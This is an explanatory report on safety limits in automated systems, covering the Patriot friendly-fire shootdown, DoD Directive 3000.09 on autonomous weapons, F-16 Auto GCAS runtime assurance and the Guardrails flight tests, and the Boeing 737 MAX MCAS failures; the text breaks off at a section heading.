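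Better identification would probably have been the most direct way to save the Tornado, but that doesn't excuse the reliance on human review. Mode 4 had also performed poorly in many training exercises, so planners had good reason to expect that some friendly aircraft would fail to reply. A crew's judgement was most needed in those cases, but the crew lacked both the information and the training to exercise it. CNAS (2017), the think tank that published Hawley's study, attributes the two shootdowns to a complex mix of human and machine failures, which fits the evidence better than blaming either alone.

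SpaceNews took the Board to mean that Patriot had too much autonomy. The Board did recommend more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training, but it listed this shortfall third. With more control alone, the battery crew that shot down the Tornado would still have seen the same misleading symbol. More operator control could also slow the response to a heavy attack, and the Board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time.

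Several of the other remedies would take effect before a crew has to decide within a minute. The Board wanted safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every way the Tornado's IFF could fail.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. The new version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

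The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the main requirements. Developers must verify and validate a weapon's hardware and software, and test it in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must complete an engagement within a time and area consistent with its commander's and operators' intentions. If it can't, it must end the engagement or request operator input before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's interface readily. If the weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again.

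Senior officials must also approve covered weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews when the military need is urgent.

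Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including most semi-autonomous weapons and certain supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery could often qualify under one of these exemptions. The exemptions are based on the assumption that a human supervisor makes a weapon safer, and the Tornado shootdown is a counterexample. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing requirements.

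It is possible to ask how much each requirement would have helped in the Tornado's case.

| Requirement | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|
| Verification, validation and realistic testing | Yes, if the tests had included many friendly aircraft, some with failed IFF |
| Limits on the time and area of an engagement | Probably not. The crew fired within about a minute at an object that seemed to be approaching them |
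| An interface that operators readily understand | No. The symbol was clear but wrong |
| Senior review | Probably not, because an exemption would have applied |
| New tests after changes | Uncertain. The surroundings had changed more than the system had |

Most of the protection would therefore have come from testing, and from whoever decided what counted as a realistic test. One operational test of Patriot had only one simulator, so the testers could exercise only one battery at a time, which can't reveal poor coordination between batteries. Testing also has to come early. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy group's report, argues that the conditions for meaningful human oversight are largely fixed once a weapon reaches the field.

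### The version in force

The January 2023 text is the latest version of the Pentagon's directive confirmed to have been published. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) dates the last update to that month, so the Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 rewrite expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but placed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

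On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which ordered an update to the directive by 3 September, within 90 days, and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. On 24 July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. If it has not, the 2023 version was still in force in December 2026.

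A week after the order, a US senator wrote to the defence secretary about the risks of rapidly updating the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. Gallego (2026) asked what would protect troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. The letter named friendly fire as one danger of weaker safeguards, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

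The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A planner who works from a computer-generated target list is in a similar position to Patriot's crew, who received a target that software had already classified, though the planner usually has more time.

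### What the directive leaves to judgement

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It sets no minimum level, and officials have disagreed about what the phrase means. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes an Army colonel who believed in 2021 that policy required a human to authorise every engagement. CSIS says the 2012 version contained no such rule. The 2023 version kept the standard, yet NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that a defence official still described the directive as keeping a human in the loop.

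A human in the loop would not have been enough, since the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had one. Officials must also judge how long an operator needs, what independent information to provide, and how many false alarms to include in training. The directive gives no figures for any of these.

Outsiders have few ways to check how officials use this discretion. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell reporters which weapons had gone through the senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, describes a provision that would require the defence secretary to notify congressional defence committees of any waiver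 within 30 days and give reasons.

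## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance: enforcing a limit in flight

On 5 May 2016, a student pilot was flying an F-16 more than 17,000 feet above Arizona when the force of a hard turn drained blood from the student's brain and the student passed out. The turn became a dive. The instructor, watching from another F-16, radioed "two recover" as the student's aircraft passed 12,500 feet, and repeated the order at 11,000 and 9,000. At about the third call, software took control, rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) reports that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds.

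The student woke to the instructor's voice, was confused for about a second and then saw the ground approaching fast. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that the recovery had already begun when the student started to pull up. The instructor told Airman Magazine, in *Point Of Recovery*, that it was unclear at first whether the student or the software had saved the aircraft. They learned which it was afterwards from the cockpit recording.

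The software was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It corrects the pilot's mistakes, reversing the arrangement in Patriot, where crews were supposed to catch the computer's. It acts without waiting for the pilot's consent because the pilot may be unconscious.

### Predicting the escape path

Older ground-warning systems alert pilots and rely on them to act. Auto GCAS flies the aircraft itself, so it must determine when to take control. To do this, it repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began at that moment.

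*Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, Skoog's 2009 slides on the NASA tests, divides this path into three phases. First, the aircraft continues as it was for a short delay. The autopilot then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. Finally, the aircraft climbs away in a straight line. The prediction accounts for the aircraft's mass, what it is carrying and its available thrust.

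The software compares the predicted path with a stored map of ground heights. It selects the map points around the path, sorts them by distance and keeps only the highest point in each distance band. This produces a two-dimensional profile of the terrain and adds a safety margin, because a peak slightly to one side counts as if it were straight ahead. Both the path and the profile also include allowances for error.

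The recovery starts when the predicted path touches the profile. The autopilot rolls the aircraft upright, pulls at 5 g until the aircraft will clear the ground, and returns control to the pilot. The autopilot has control for only seconds, and the pilot can interrupt the recovery.

Skoog uses seconds instead of feet to measure how close the aircraft is to hitting the ground. The student's aircraft lost more than 900 feet a second, so 1,800 feet of spare height would have lasted less than two seconds. In a gentle descent of 30 feet a second, the same height would last a minute. The test team therefore used "available reaction time", the longest the recovery could be delayed and still succeed. At zero, an aircraft that began its recovery immediately would just scrape the ground.

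### Why preventing collisions comes third

Skoog lists three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. The order determines which requirement takes precedence when two conflict. It does not rank what matters most about the system, since a system that never activated would satisfy the first two requirements perfectly and be useless.

"Do no harm" means that Auto GCAS should act only when doing so is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. Hobbs and colleagues list some of the resulting conditions. The system must not activate during aerial refuelling, when a sudden climb could cause a collision with the tanker. It must also stay inactive if the aircraft is flying too slowly for the manoeuvre, or if equipment it depends on has failed. In each case the designers accepted that the system might fail to prevent a crash.

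The second requirement exists because fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose and can switch the system off. Hobbs and colleagues report that during the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single unnecessary fly-up would probably make pilots turn it off. Suppose one version could prevent every crash but annoyed half the pilots into switching it off, while another could prevent 90% of crashes and everyone left it on. If the pilots who switched off the first version were as likely to need it as those who left it on, it would prevent only 50% of crashes, compared with 90% for the second.

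In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) found the same problem in civil aviation, where pilots often ignore or disable systems prone to nuisance alerts. They classify an activation as a nuisance if it comes too early but the pilot can safely leave it alone, and as a hazard, which falls under "do no harm", if the pilot has to intervene to prevent an accident.

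In 1995, researchers studied how early is too early for the system to take control. They asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and to start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the designers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds. If less than 1.5 seconds remain, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so taking control is not a nuisance. Auto GCAS therefore has to act between 1.5 seconds and zero. At the student's rate of descent, the aircraft would lose roughly 1,400 feet in that time.

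Pilots can also adjust the margin. A normal mode has buffers that suit most flying, and a minimum mode reduces them for very low flights but gives less protection.

### Testing it against a mountain

The test crews had to fly at the ground to find out whether the system worked. Skoog planned to simulate every run first and to begin flying with at least four seconds of available reaction time. The crews would then repeat selected runs with three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if they became uncomfortable. Control room staff would watch the aircraft's altitude, speed, dive and bank, and could call off a run. The planned tests covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives up to vertical, and both upright and inverted flight.

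Other flights tested for unwanted activations, first in set manoeuvres and then in more realistic flying. On the programme's last flight, the crew flew low through the canyons of the Sierra Nevada. A design engineer on board saw the aircraft kick up dirt from the desert floor without setting off the system, according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010). By the end of that flight, the programme had completed 103 flights and over 141 flying hours.

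Airman Magazine reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing, with no failures. If these had been a random sample of dangerous dives, they would show with 95% confidence that the system fails less than about once in 560 attempts. But the testers chose the dives and prepared for them, so the result is better evidence that the recovery works as designed than of how many real crashes it will prevent.

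The Air Force also had to check that Auto GCAS addressed the right problem, and it lacked good evidence of this for years after the system worked. Auto GCAS was fully functional in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of how it read its accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out flying hours, so nobody could calculate accident rates from it. After adding them, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure.

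Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest published count of rescues, 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organizations helped develop the system. Neither total is dated, so the true number may now be higher.

Each of these rescues involves a judgement about what would have happened without the system. Futurism describes two pilots who passed out over Nevada in the same year. Both woke during the recovery and helped pull up, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that they would have been too late on their own. Six other pilots lost consciousness that year without the system taking over, so those blackouts don't count as rescues.

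### Runtime assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, which overrides unsafe commands during operation. A system with the same four parts can protect a drone, a car or a spacecraft.

| Part | What it does | In Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | Flies or drives in normal operation | The pilot |
| Monitor | Checks that a safe recovery is still possible | The comparison between escape path and terrain |
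| Switch | Selects which commands reach the controls | The handover to the autopilot |
| Recovery controller | Brings the system back to safety | The roll and 5 g pull |

Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper on control systems. A later paper summed up the idea as using simplicity to control complexity. The primary controller can be as complicated as its designers like, as long as the other three parts are trustworthy.

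The monitor must intervene before the system breaks a limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. The monitor must keep the car within a smaller set of states, from which the recovery controller can still stop it in time.

Call this smaller set S. Let x be the system's present state, u the command from the primary controller, and F(x, u) the state that the command would produce one step later. The switching rule is:

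if F(x, u) is in S, accept u; otherwise, use the recovery command

Designers choose S so that the recovery controller keeps the system in S from any starting point inside it. A system that starts in S therefore stays there at every step, because the rule accepts only commands that keep it in S, and recovery commands also keep it there. This holds even if the primary controller is faulty or adversarial.

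Engineers can work out a formula for the boundary of S in advance, which makes it quick to check whether a state is in S, but finding such a formula is often impossible for a complicated machine. The monitor can instead simulate the recovery from the next state and see whether it ends safely, as Auto GCAS does.

### A braking example

Suppose a car must stop before a line. It is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and takes half a second to begin braking. The distance it needs is what it covers during the delay plus its stopping distance:

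20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

The recovery controller must therefore have control by the time the car is 50 metres from the line, and it may need control slightly earlier. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car travels 2 metres between checks. At 51 metres the car is still safe, but a command to hold its speed would put it at 49 metres by the next check, so the monitor must reject the command now.

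A driver would notice nothing until this point, then feel full braking. If the monitor returned control as soon as the car was back in S, a driver who kept pressing the accelerator could make the car alternate rapidly between braking and accelerating. One remedy is to keep the recovery controller in control until the danger has passed, as Auto GCAS does.

Another is to replace the switch with an optimisation. At each moment, the software chooses the permitted command closest to the one the driver wants. Let h be the spare distance, meaning the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully. The rule is:

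minimise (u − desired u)², subject to: rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

The condition limits how fast the car can use up its spare distance. When the car has plenty of spare distance, the driver can use it quickly. As h approaches zero, the permitted rate also approaches zero, so the car can't cross the boundary. The constant k sets how early the software begins to interfere.

For this car, the condition is u ≤ 5 × (k × h / speed − 1), where u is the acceleration and negative values mean braking. The following limits apply at 20 metres per second if k is 0.5 per second. The distances include the 10 metres the car covers during the delay.

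| Distance to the line | Spare distance | Highest acceleration allowed by the optimisation | What the simple switch does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 m | 80 m | 5 m/s² | Nothing |
| 90 m | 40 m | 0 (the car may hold its speed) | Nothing |
| 70 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² (half braking) | Nothing |
| 50 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (full braking) | Full braking |

Each row assumes that the car arrives travelling at 20 metres per second, although the optimisation would already have slowed it. If the driver is braking harder than the limit requires, the software does not change the command.

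The optimisation is smoother, but it starts to restrict the driver much sooner than the switch does. Doubling k would leave the driver free to accelerate up to the 90-metre point, but braking would then build up more abruptly. Auto GCAS must avoid disturbing pilots who fly low on purpose, so a late, violent manoeuvre suits it better than an early, gentle one.

### What ASTM F3269-21 asks designers to show

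Auto GCAS also influenced the rules for uncrewed aircraft. According to Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, NASA adapted the software to other types of aircraft, and this work attracted the FAA's attention. ASTM then set up a working group, which published the first edition of its runtime assurance standard in 2017. The 2021 edition, F3269-21, is titled *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*.

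The standard applies to any "complex function", meaning anything on the aircraft that has not gone through aviation's usual assurance process. This could be a neural network, or an ordinary car part whose maker won't share the source code. Designers surround it with a monitor, a switch, one or more recovery functions and an input manager that checks incoming data. They must develop these parts to the level of assurance the aircraft's safety assessment requires. Nagarajan and colleagues, who helped draft the 2021 edition, explain that this is the level the complex function would have needed without the protection.

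The central idea is coverage, which means that designers need a monitor that can detect trouble and a recovery function that can deal with it in every condition where the complex function will operate. Suppose a delivery drone's monitor relies on a camera that works only in daylight. Night flights are outside its coverage, so the designers must add another monitor or forbid them. If the recovery is a vertical landing, the designers must also decide how to handle flights over a motorway, where landing would be dangerous.

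Designers then set bounds that the aircraft must never cross, and place the monitor's trigger far enough inside them to allow for every delay. ASTM counts any crossing of a bound as a failure of the runtime assurance system, whatever the complex function did to cause it. Designers write all this into the aircraft's specification as requirements, which they verify and validate in the normal way.

Verifying a simple monitor is usually much easier than verifying a learned controller. In civil aviation, a catastrophic failure must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flying, which nobody can demonstrate by test flying. For a simple monitor, engineers can use proof instead. The braking monitor compares a distance with a formula that depends on speed, and a short calculation shows that the formula is right for every speed. A neural network that steers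 from camera images may contain millions of learned numbers, and nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image.

The proof also remains valid when the primary controller changes, so an engineer can retrain the neural network every week without repeating the work on the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues still want some independent confidence in the primary controller, because a drone is not very useful if the monitor constantly has to intervene.

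This advantage depends on the danger being simple to measure. Terrain doesn't move, so Auto GCAS can look it up on a map. A monitor that protects pedestrians from a car must first recognise pedestrians, which may require another neural network. The monitor would then contain the kind of component that was too complicated to verify.

### The Guardrails flights

Auto GCAS takes full control for a few seconds. Guardrails, a newer system, combines the pilot's commands with its own and gradually shifts the balance between them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 tests over five flights in the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 modified for research. The flights took place in September 2024 at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

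Guardrails predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, and finds the smallest safety margin along that path. The backup in these tests was a level 180-degree turn. If h is the smallest margin, the command sent to the aircraft is:

(1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, where λ = e^(−βh)

Far from any limit, h is large and λ is close to zero, so the pilot flies normally. At the boundary, h is zero and λ is one, which gives the backup full control. The constant β determines how sharply control shifts between the pilot and the backup. This formula takes less computing than an optimisation, which matters for an aircraft model with eight changing quantities.

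In one test, Guardrails had to keep the aircraft between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to fly past both limits. The aircraft stayed within them, and the pilot kept at least partial control throughout. In another, the pilot flew straight at a geofence, an invisible boundary. Guardrails banked the aircraft until it was parallel to the boundary, then kept it there while the pilot tried for about 25 seconds to turn across. Later tests combined the geofence with limits on altitude and g-force, and in one of them the pilot spent ten minutes repeatedly trying to break the limits.

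The aircraft never crossed an altitude limit or a geofence in the results that Singletary and colleagues present, but it did exceed the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. Guardrails had capped its command at 4 g, but the real aircraft slightly overshot the command, which the simplified model did not predict. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot pushed against the altitude floor. A stronger backup would have reduced this, but the team chose to leave the pilot more control.

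These are good results for a first trial on a full-size aeroplane, especially as the pilots were trying to defeat the system. The mathematics applies equally to an AI pilot, but a person flew every test, so the flights did not test the faster or stranger combinations of commands that an AI might issue.

Trials in a light aircraft suggest how the approach might work outside the military. LeClair and colleagues describe 53 flights (61.3 hours in total) in which NASA's collision avoidance software controlled a commercially available autopilot. The system avoided the ground in re-creations of real accidents and caused few nuisance activations, but the testers also found critical deficiencies in the software.

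Such autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, so they need more room than an F-16 would at the same speed. The trials suggest that having several escape routes can partly make up for this. An aircraft that can turn away from a mountain doesn't have to start climbing as early as one that can only go over it.

### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee holds only if the monitor has the system's correct position. If the car's sensor overestimates the distance to the line by 5 metres, the car starts braking 45 metres away and crosses the line at about 25 kilometres an hour. Bad data can also make the recovery itself dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues warn that with a faulty navigation unit, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its software therefore checks its inputs and stays inactive if it finds a failure. In the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, an automatic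 system acted on a single faulty sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

The system can safely stay inactive only when nothing is wrong with the flight. If the navigation unit fails shortly before the pilot passes out, nobody is flying the aircraft. Designers can reduce the risk with a second, independent source of data, but they must still choose whether the system should act on doubtful information or do nothing.

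The model of the machine can also be wrong. On a wet road, the car might brake at 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 5 and need 90 metres to stop. A monitor that waited until 50 metres before the line to brake would let the car cross it at about 51 kilometres an hour. Guardrails used a model that left out changes in airspeed, and the aircraft lost speed rapidly in some tests. None of the limits covered speed, so the aircraft could slow down without breaking any of them. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air.

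Sometimes no safe recovery exists. The switching rule keeps a system in S only if it starts there, and events can take it out of S even without a bad command. If a lorry pulls out 30 metres ahead of the braking car, even a perfect monitor can only reduce the speed of the impact.

Two limits can also conflict. An aircraft about to hit a hill may be able to avoid it only by turning into forbidden airspace. One NASA design deals with the most serious threat first, so it would avoid the hill and cross the boundary. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but it costs more and takes longer to develop, and engineers would have a larger monitor to verify.

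The ability to override Auto GCAS protects a conscious pilot if the software is wrong. But a pilot who is disoriented in cloud may believe that the aircraft is climbing when it is diving and could override a correct recovery, and the software can't distinguish that override from a justified one.

The designers reduced this conflict by choosing a manoeuvre that pilots already knew. Pilots are trained to roll level and pull up, so the aircraft's behaviour is easy to understand even when it surprises them. In May 2016 the student woke up and pulled back on the stick when the autopilot was already pulling up. Pilots who realise that they are disoriented can also start the recovery themselves.

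### Autoland

Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft, takes over for the rest of the flight. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start itself if the pilot stops responding. It selects an airport, flies there, lands and stops the aircraft. It reportedly made its first landing in a real emergency in December 2025.

Autoland's recovery controller is more complex than that of Auto GCAS, which needs one manoeuvre and a map. Autoland has to consider weather, fuel and runway length, and warn other traffic, so engineers lose much of the benefit of verifying only a small, trusted part. LeClair and colleagues cite Autoland as a precedent for certifying automatic systems that step in during emergencies, and expect regulators to accept less redundancy when the likely alternative is a fatal crash.

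That reasoning is sound only if the system rarely activates without an emergency. Autoland has more time than Auto GCAS to check for one, because the aircraft can stay in level flight while the software prompts the pilot to respond. Auto GCAS can return control to the pilot after a climb, but Autoland may have nobody to return it to, so it has to continue until the aircraft has stopped. An automated car does much the same in a minimal risk manoeuvre when its driver fails to take over.

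## The Boeing 737 MAX: a limit that grew without being revalidated

Like Auto GCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) of the Boeing 737 MAX airliner was meant to act briefly, rarely and without the pilot's consent. False sensor readings set it off repeatedly on Lion Air 610, which crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and on Ethiopian Airlines 302, which crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people in all. During development, Boeing had roughly quadrupled the stated limit on how far MCAS could move part of the tail, but kept the safety rating it had given the smaller limit.

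### What MCAS did

The MAX has bigger engines than the previous 737 model. At a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety committee's final report on Lion Air 610, gives two reasons this mattered. Certification rules did not allow the controls to become lighter as the aircraft approached a stall. Boeing also wanted the MAX to handle so much like its predecessor that 737 pilots would need no simulator training.

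Pilots point an airliner's nose up or down with two surfaces on the tail. The control column moves the elevators, which are hinged panels at the back of the horizontal stabiliser. Switches on the control wheel tilt the whole stabiliser, and pilots use them to trim the aircraft so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column. MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down. It activated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack was above a threshold.

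MCAS took that angle from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Boeing also disabled a protective cut-out whenever MCAS was active. On a 737, pulling back on the column normally stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling.

The original limit was 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement. Flight tests showed that the aircraft needed a larger correction near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 at high speed. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees nose-down from level, so the low-speed limit rose from a seventh of that range to more than half.

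### Why the cap didn't limit the total

The limit applied to each activation separately. If the pilot used the trim switches, MCAS reset, and five seconds later it could act again if the sensor still showed a high angle of attack. The designers assumed that a pilot who used the switches would trim the aircraft completely, so each activation would start with the aircraft in trim.

Suppose the stabiliser starts level and every activation moves it the full 2.5 degrees. If the pilot then trims back 2 degrees, the next activation starts half a degree further down. The table shows when the stabiliser would reach its stop at 4.2 degrees.

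| What the pilot does after each activation | When the stabiliser reaches its stop |
|---|---|
| Trims back all 2.5 degrees | Never |
| Trims back 2 degrees | Fifth activation |
| Trims back 1 degree | Third activation |
| Taps the switch, with almost no effect | Second activation |
| Doesn't touch the switches | Never, because MCAS does not reset |

A pilot who used the trim switches to reverse 80% of each MCAS movement would still have lost control, and would have done better not to use them at all. Under the original 0.6-degree limit, even a pilot who only tapped the switches would have kept control until the seventh activation.

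Lion Air 610's flight recorder shows one such exchange, soon after the captain handed control to the first officer. The cockpit trim indicator, on which zero is fully nose-down, read 5.4. MCAS ran for eight seconds and lowered it to 3.4, and the first officer trimmed back to 3.6, so two more exchanges like that would have brought it to zero.

The higher limit also made the pilot's reaction time more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so a 0.6-degree movement took about two seconds, and a pilot who responded after ten seconds had no more to correct than one who responded after three. A 2.5-degree movement took more than nine seconds, so a pilot who responded after four seconds had about 1.1 degrees to correct, while one who responded after ten had the full 2.5.

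### How a failure gets its severity rating

US certification rule 25.1309 requires failures with worse effects to be less likely. To apply it, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list the ways a function could go wrong, describe what each would do to the aircraft and its occupants, and rate the effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. According to KNKT, a major failure may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, a hazardous one up to once in 10 million, and a catastrophic one up to once in a billion.

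The hazard rating depends on what the crew does. A stabiliser that moves nose-down by itself will crash the aircraft if nobody responds, but it only adds to the pilots' workload if they notice at once and correct it. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, on the grounds that pilots could counter it with the column alone.

The major rating determined how closely Boeing had to examine MCAS. Only failures rated hazardous or catastrophic require a component-by-component study of failures or a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. KNKT thinks the component-by-component study would have exposed the reliance on one sensor. The rating also allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor.

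The probability calculation leaves out human error, even where the crew is the main protection against a failure. According to KNKT, false stall warnings, mostly caused by faulty angle-of-attack sensors, occurred 25 times on 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, or roughly once in 10 million hours. If a false reading led to a crash whenever the crew responded wrongly, crews would have to respond correctly at least 99% of the time to keep such crashes below one in a billion hours. MCAS acted on false readings on three known flights, and two of them crashed. Three flights are too few to give a reliable success rate, but two crashes in three flights would be unlikely if crews responded correctly 99% of the time.

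Boeing did rate the failure as hazardous in a less common part of the flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which an aircraft may fly. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) reports that Boeing met the stricter requirement there by multiplying the chance of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance of being in that part of the envelope. The failure itself could then be as frequent as once in 10,000 hours. The report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. JATR said this was not a standard approach, and that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance meant for choosing flight tests.

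### The four-second pilot

Boeing made the same four assumptions about pilots for all its aircraft models. The first was that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted control movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way. The second was that this would not take exceptional skill or strength. The third was that they would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column. The fourth was that they would follow any procedure they had memorised for the failure.

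FAA guidance for test flights commonly allows one second to recognise a failure and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) found that manufacturers had turned these times into a design assumption, and that Boeing expected the stabiliser to move only a little over one degree before the pilot responded.

JATR found no studies to support the figures. The three-second reaction time dates back at least to guidance from 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In FAA experiments with private pilots, some took many seconds, and in some cases minutes, to recognise and respond to malfunctions. In a NASA study, working airline pilots also took substantially longer than the time given in the guidance, even when they expected the event. Test pilots know which failure is coming and how to respond, so the guidance may suit test flights but be wrong for routine flights.

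Boeing's tests of how the aircraft handled when out of trim also involved less stabiliser movement than MCAS could produce. They covered 0.6 degrees, which is how far the pilot's trim switches move the stabiliser in three seconds. MCAS, which was faster, would have moved it 0.81 degrees in that time.

### What the simulator left out

In late 2012 Boeing put pilots in a motion simulator and ran the stabiliser nose-down at the same rate and for the same time as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop.

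The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, explains that Boeing's simulator tests fed in the stabiliser movement directly instead of simulating the false angle-of-attack reading that could cause it. On a real aircraft, the same false reading also sets off the stick shaker, a motor that rattles the column to warn of a stall, along with warnings that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagree. The simulator pilots therefore had one problem with clear symptoms and did not have to pick it out from several others.

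Boeing also did not simulate repeated activations. Its engineers and test pilots discussed them and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed the pilot would trim out each movement.

KNKT's report gives two accounts of whether anyone tested the new 2.5-degree limit. In the first, taken from Boeing's documents, pilots evaluated it in the simulator at low speed and rated it minor. In the second, the simulator tests covered only the 0.6-degree movement. Even the first account, which is more favourable to Boeing, describes a test of one activation without the other warnings, so it does not support the assumption that failed.

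Boeing concluded that the overall rating was still major because high-speed activation had always been the more severe case, and the limit at high speed had barely changed. That argument would have been reasonable if each activation had happened alone.

### How the change escaped notice

Boeing reviewed the hazard assessment after raising the limit, but it did not update the stabiliser's system safety assessment, where FAA flight-control specialists would have looked. It did tell the FAA's flight-test staff about the increase. JATR found that separate groups had each received only part of the information about MCAS, and that the FAA had delegated a high proportion of approvals to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. JATR believes that specialists who knew the details would probably have demanded a special review, which would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevators.

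The rules for modified aircraft made the problem harder to see. The review for an amended certificate covers whatever has changed and whatever the change affects. MCAS was new, but it didn't affect the existing sensor. The danger was that the sensor could now move the stabiliser through MCAS. JATR recommended that reviews also cover the parts of an aircraft that affect whatever has changed.

Another rule, 25.1302, covers equipment that crews use. According to Neogi and colleagues, it requires the equipment to behave predictably and unambiguously and to let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. Boeing did not identify MCAS as covered by the rule, so nobody assessed it against these requirements.

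Pilots didn't know about MCAS either. In March 2016, the same month it decided to raise the limit, Boeing began asking the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the crew manual. It argued that the function ran in the background, that crews would not normally encounter it, and that existing procedures covered its failures. The FAA agreed. The result was a severe form of mode confusion, because the crews could not have correctly understood a function they had never heard of.

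### Three flights

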